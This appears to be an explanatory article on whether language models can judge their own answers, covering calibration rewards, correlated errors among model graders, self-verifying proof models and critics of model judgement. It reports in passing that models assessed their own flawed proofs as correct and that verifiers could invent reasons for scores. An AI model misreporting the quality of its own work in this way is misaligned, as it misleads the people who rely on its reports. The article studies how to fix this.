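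If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence of q = p, which gives p². More reliable answers therefore still get a higher expected reward. The first term, which rewards correctness, matters because a model scored only on its confidence could get full marks by deliberately giving wrong answers with 0% confidence.

Both copies trained on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. Damani and colleagues then tested them on new questions of this kind and on six other sets, including trivia, mathematics and science:

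| | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | AUROC, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward that also scores confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The right-or-wrong reward did not depend on the model's stated confidence, and the figures for it match what a model would get by always stating 100%. With 63% of answers right, always stating 100% gives an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.5. On the other tasks, where 53.9% of answers were right, it gives an ECE of 0.46 and the same AUROC.

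Scoring the model's stated confidence during training fixed most of this on the trained task, with almost no loss of accuracy. The training was necessary, because asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty only lowered the ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. This is good evidence that rewards affect stated confidence. But the base model's stated confidence was very poor before any reinforcement learning, with an ECE of 0.53. A base model may have well-calibrated word probabilities without having learned to express them as a percentage.

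The improvement carried over only partly to other tasks. AUROC was about as high as on the trained task, so the model's confidence scores still separated its better answers from its worse ones. The ECE was 0.21, less than half that of the ordinary model but seven times that on the trained task. The model had apparently learned which of its answers were doubtful, but not how hard the new tasks were. In a second experiment, which trained the model on mathematics, the new reward cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other tasks. Damani and colleagues describe the remaining error on unfamiliar tasks as often high.

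Later papers describe practical problems with this kind of reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* points out that reinforcement learning can strengthen only outputs the model already produces. If a model never outputs "20%", the reward cannot favour it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that Damani and colleagues' reward pushed stated confidence towards the extremes and made training unstable. It proposes training the answer and the confidence separately.

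### Two models with the same mistake

Confidence rewards need an answer key. Without one, developers often have a second model check the first, which works only if the two make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. The more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, even if different companies had built them.

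Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. Exam writers try to include a tempting wrong option, and students fall for it too. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how often people's errors match, so the 60% doesn't show that models are more alike than people are. The agreement still matters when one model grades another. Each grader in the study overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. It also underrated more accurate models, because it sometimes marked their right answers as wrong.

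The same thing happened with Lee's three exam answers about happiness. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4, which come from three different companies, each attributed the 17-year-old's formal answer to the 28-year-old in more than half of its 42 sessions without context. Someone who asked all three could have received the same confident but wrong attribution from each.

How often two checkers accept the same false claim depends on how accurate each one is and on how much their errors overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula. If the checkers accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

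p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers each accept 20% of 1,000 false claims and their errors are unrelated, both accept 40 of the claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 88. Replacing one checker to lower the correlation to 0.2 reduces the 88 to 72, while halving both checkers' error rates and keeping the correlation at 0.3 reduces it to 37. Improving accuracy therefore often helps more than making the checkers more independent.

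Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open models, which judged fixed claims from five datasets. After a correction for models' tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false, depending on the pair and the dataset. By one method, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, that share rose slightly.

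Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of opposite claims to show that logic can expose some shared mistakes without an answer key. A model that accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72 must be wrong about one of them. But if it accepts only the false claim, its verdicts are consistent and the check misses the mistake.

Shared mistakes can't explain every failure of judgement. For example, they don't explain the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured, because the model had the same knowledge in both conversations and still rated its patches differently.

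### Errors that a model makes every time

A model asked about its own answer is like a checker who shares all of the writer's mistakes. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) investigates what a model can still learn about its own accuracy.

Researchers trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them, and tested the models on topics that were not used in training. The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. Part of this gain may come from a change of method, since the researchers asked for confidence in words before training and read it from the models' internal activity afterwards.

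The trained predictions followed the model's true accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on less familiar questions they followed how consistently the model favoured one option over the others.

Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, and a model has wrongly learned that it is Sydney:

| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Perth | Chance of being right | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
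| Model that learned the wrong answer | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Model that learned the right answer | 1% | 97% | 1% | 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |

Consistency here is 1 minus the ratio of the four probabilities' entropy to its maximum, so it is 0 for an even split and 1 for complete certainty. The two models have the same consistency, so a prediction based on consistency alone would give them the same confidence. Consistency can help identify questions on which a model's answers vary, but not errors that the model makes every time.

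On medical topics it hadn't trained on, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They were far too high on many questions that it reliably got wrong, and never fell below 25%, the score expected from guessing. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. But when models trained on arithmetic were given questions about science or medicine, their predictions followed consistency again.

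Yax and colleagues compare the two signals to ways of knowing a person. A model can learn its accuracy on a topic from its past results, as a friend learns someone's taste in films, but those results don't reveal much about other topics. Consistency is available for any question, so it carries over to new topics. They argue that a model may have no better internal signal, because a firmly learned falsehood can produce the same one as a firmly learned truth.

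Consistency is still a useful guide when a model's consistent answers are mostly right, and it becomes more useful as the model's knowledge improves. But the remaining errors may be harder to catch. On Kelly and colleagues' exam, GPT-6.2 Astra made few errors but repeated most of them on every try, so inconsistency would rarely have revealed them. Yax and colleagues, however, studied small models that answered without written reasoning. A model that reasons may detect that its answer contradicts something else it has learned. If it could do this on unfamiliar topics, the limit would be less serious than the small models' results suggest.

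Anthropic's researchers found a related failure in 2025 when they traced signals inside an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model declines to answer questions about a person. When it recognises the name, an internal "known name" signal turns that refusal off. When the researchers artificially activated the signal for an invented person, the model made up facts about him. The signal detects familiarity, which usually but not always comes with knowledge, so the same thing can happen naturally if the model has seen a name before but has learned almost nothing about the person.

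### Training a model to mark its own proofs

A proof gives us more to check than the name of a capital does, because we can test whether each step follows from the earlier ones. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could train a model to find the flaws in its own proofs.

At first it couldn't. When the model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even if a separate verifier easily found flaws. The training then had three stages:

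- Verifier: mathematicians gave sample proofs 1, 0.5 or 0, for complete, nearly complete and badly flawed. A model learned to predict these scores and list the flaws.
- Check on the verifier: a verifier could give a bad proof the right score and invent the reasons. The researchers therefore trained a model to judge whether the listed flaws were real, and used its verdicts to train the verifier further. By this model's ratings, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.
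- Writer: the proof-writing model had to assess each of its own proofs. The proof's quality counted for 76% of the reward and the accuracy of the assessment for 24%.

Under this reward, a worthless proof earns up to 0.24 if the model honestly describes it as worthless, and nothing if the model presents it as perfect. The model earns the full reward only if both the proof and its assessment of the proof are correct. Like the confidence reward of Damani and colleagues, this reward scores a failed attempt higher when the model is honest about the failure.

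The final model wrote and checked its own proofs in three competitions from 2024 and 2025, which had 24 problems in total. It compared many candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times, and repeatedly revised the best. Mathematicians graded the proofs it finally chose and found that it had fully solved 20 problems. On the Putnam, a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. Shao and colleagues report that the model's proofs for the solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs for the unsolved ones.

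The result counts against the idea that a writer and a checker with the same training must miss the same errors, because one model did both jobs here. It also suggests that the earlier leniency came largely from training that had never rewarded honest assessment. The evidence that revision alone improved the output is weaker, because the model's own verifier scored that experiment.

All of the tests were in mathematics, and nobody has shown that this model also became more honest about facts or computer programs. The 20 solved problems came from competitions, where every question has a solution that fits on a few pages. Other kinds of training have improved other parts of judgement, such as correcting an answer or predicting which research idea will work, but those improvements were also mostly on tasks like the ones used in training.

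### Does judgement need contact with the world?

Some critics think that no amount of such training will be enough. Walter Quattrociocchi, who studies human judgement at Sapienza University of Rome, argues this in the Scientific American essay. He asks readers to imagine a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never encountered a body. The doctor's diagnoses might sound right, but most patients would stop trusting them after learning where the diagnoses came from.

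The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model only matches patterns in text. "Where a human evaluates, a model predicts," as Quattrociocchi puts it.
2. Judgement needs something else, such as contact with the world. A model can't check its output against reality, in his view, and can't know when it is making something up "because it cannot represent truth in the first place".
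3. Better training on text therefore can't give a model judgement.

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that AI systems perform extremely well and then fail unexpectedly on similar problems. She links this unevenness to human qualities she thinks they lack. People are "active seekers of information, not passive predictors of next tokens", and they have bodies, drives of their own, and a deep concern for the consequences of their actions. She quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". She also reports the opposing view of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that a network has to learn a model of the world to predict text well.

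Quattrociocchi's evidence for the first premise comes from experiments he ran with colleagues. In one, 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources and explained their ratings. The ratings were often similar, but people referred to facts, past events and experience, while the models' explanations followed patterns of language. An explanation is weak evidence of how a person or model reached a rating, though, because both can justify a rating after making it.

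Older experiments provide more direct evidence that next-word training shapes how models work. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on messages in a simple cipher. GPT-4 decoded 51% of them when the original was a likely English sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding rule was the same. A model like this is biased towards plausible answers, and when those answers are wrong, the errors are the hardest to notice. But McCoy and colleagues are explicit that they claim some tasks are harder for models, not impossible. Models have since broken far harder ciphers, and this result can't show that they only match patterns.

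The main reply accepts much of the first premise and rejects the second. An experienced doctor recognises many illnesses at a glance after seeing thousands of cases and learning how they turned out. If this is judgement, judgement is at least partly learned pattern recognition, which Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas regard as an ingredient of intelligence. People's confidence may also work more like a model's than it seems. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people's confidence in what they had seen depended more on how consistent their answers were than on how accurate they were. People have no direct access to the truth either, so they have to rely on how firmly they believe something.

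Evidence from models' internal activity also counts against the claim that they can't represent truth. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take this activity as input, to separate true claims from false ones. The probes were more accurate than the models' written verdicts, and two probes accepted the same false claim 9.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for two written verdicts. The internal activity therefore contained some information about truth that was missing from the written verdicts. A critic could answer that the probes had only detected what true statements usually sound like, and probes often work less well on new kinds of claims.

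The criticism that models have no contact with the world fits chatbots better than agents. A coding agent runs its program and reads the error message, so it checks its output against something other than text. Mitchell could fairly reply that an error message provides far less contact with the world than a childhood does, and that the agent doesn't care whether the program works. But it isn't obvious that checking a proof requires a body or a personal stake in the result.

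If judgement is defined as a relation between a mind and the world, experiments can't settle the second premise, because a model could match the best human judges on every test and still have no judgement. If judgement means reaching reliable verdicts, experiments can test the premise. A team of bots has already tied with professional forecasters on questions about real events, which is evidence against it.

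The conclusion of Mitchell's argument is the easiest part to test, because it implies that training won't produce better verdicts. This is already false for the tasks used in training. The argument holds up better on unfamiliar tasks, where the models of Damani and colleagues improved only partly and those of Yax and colleagues fell back on consistency. A fair test would train a model to judge its answers in several fields, then measure its confidence on questions it consistently gets wrong in a field it had never practised. It would also measure people's confidence on questions they consistently get wrong, since they may not notice such errors either.
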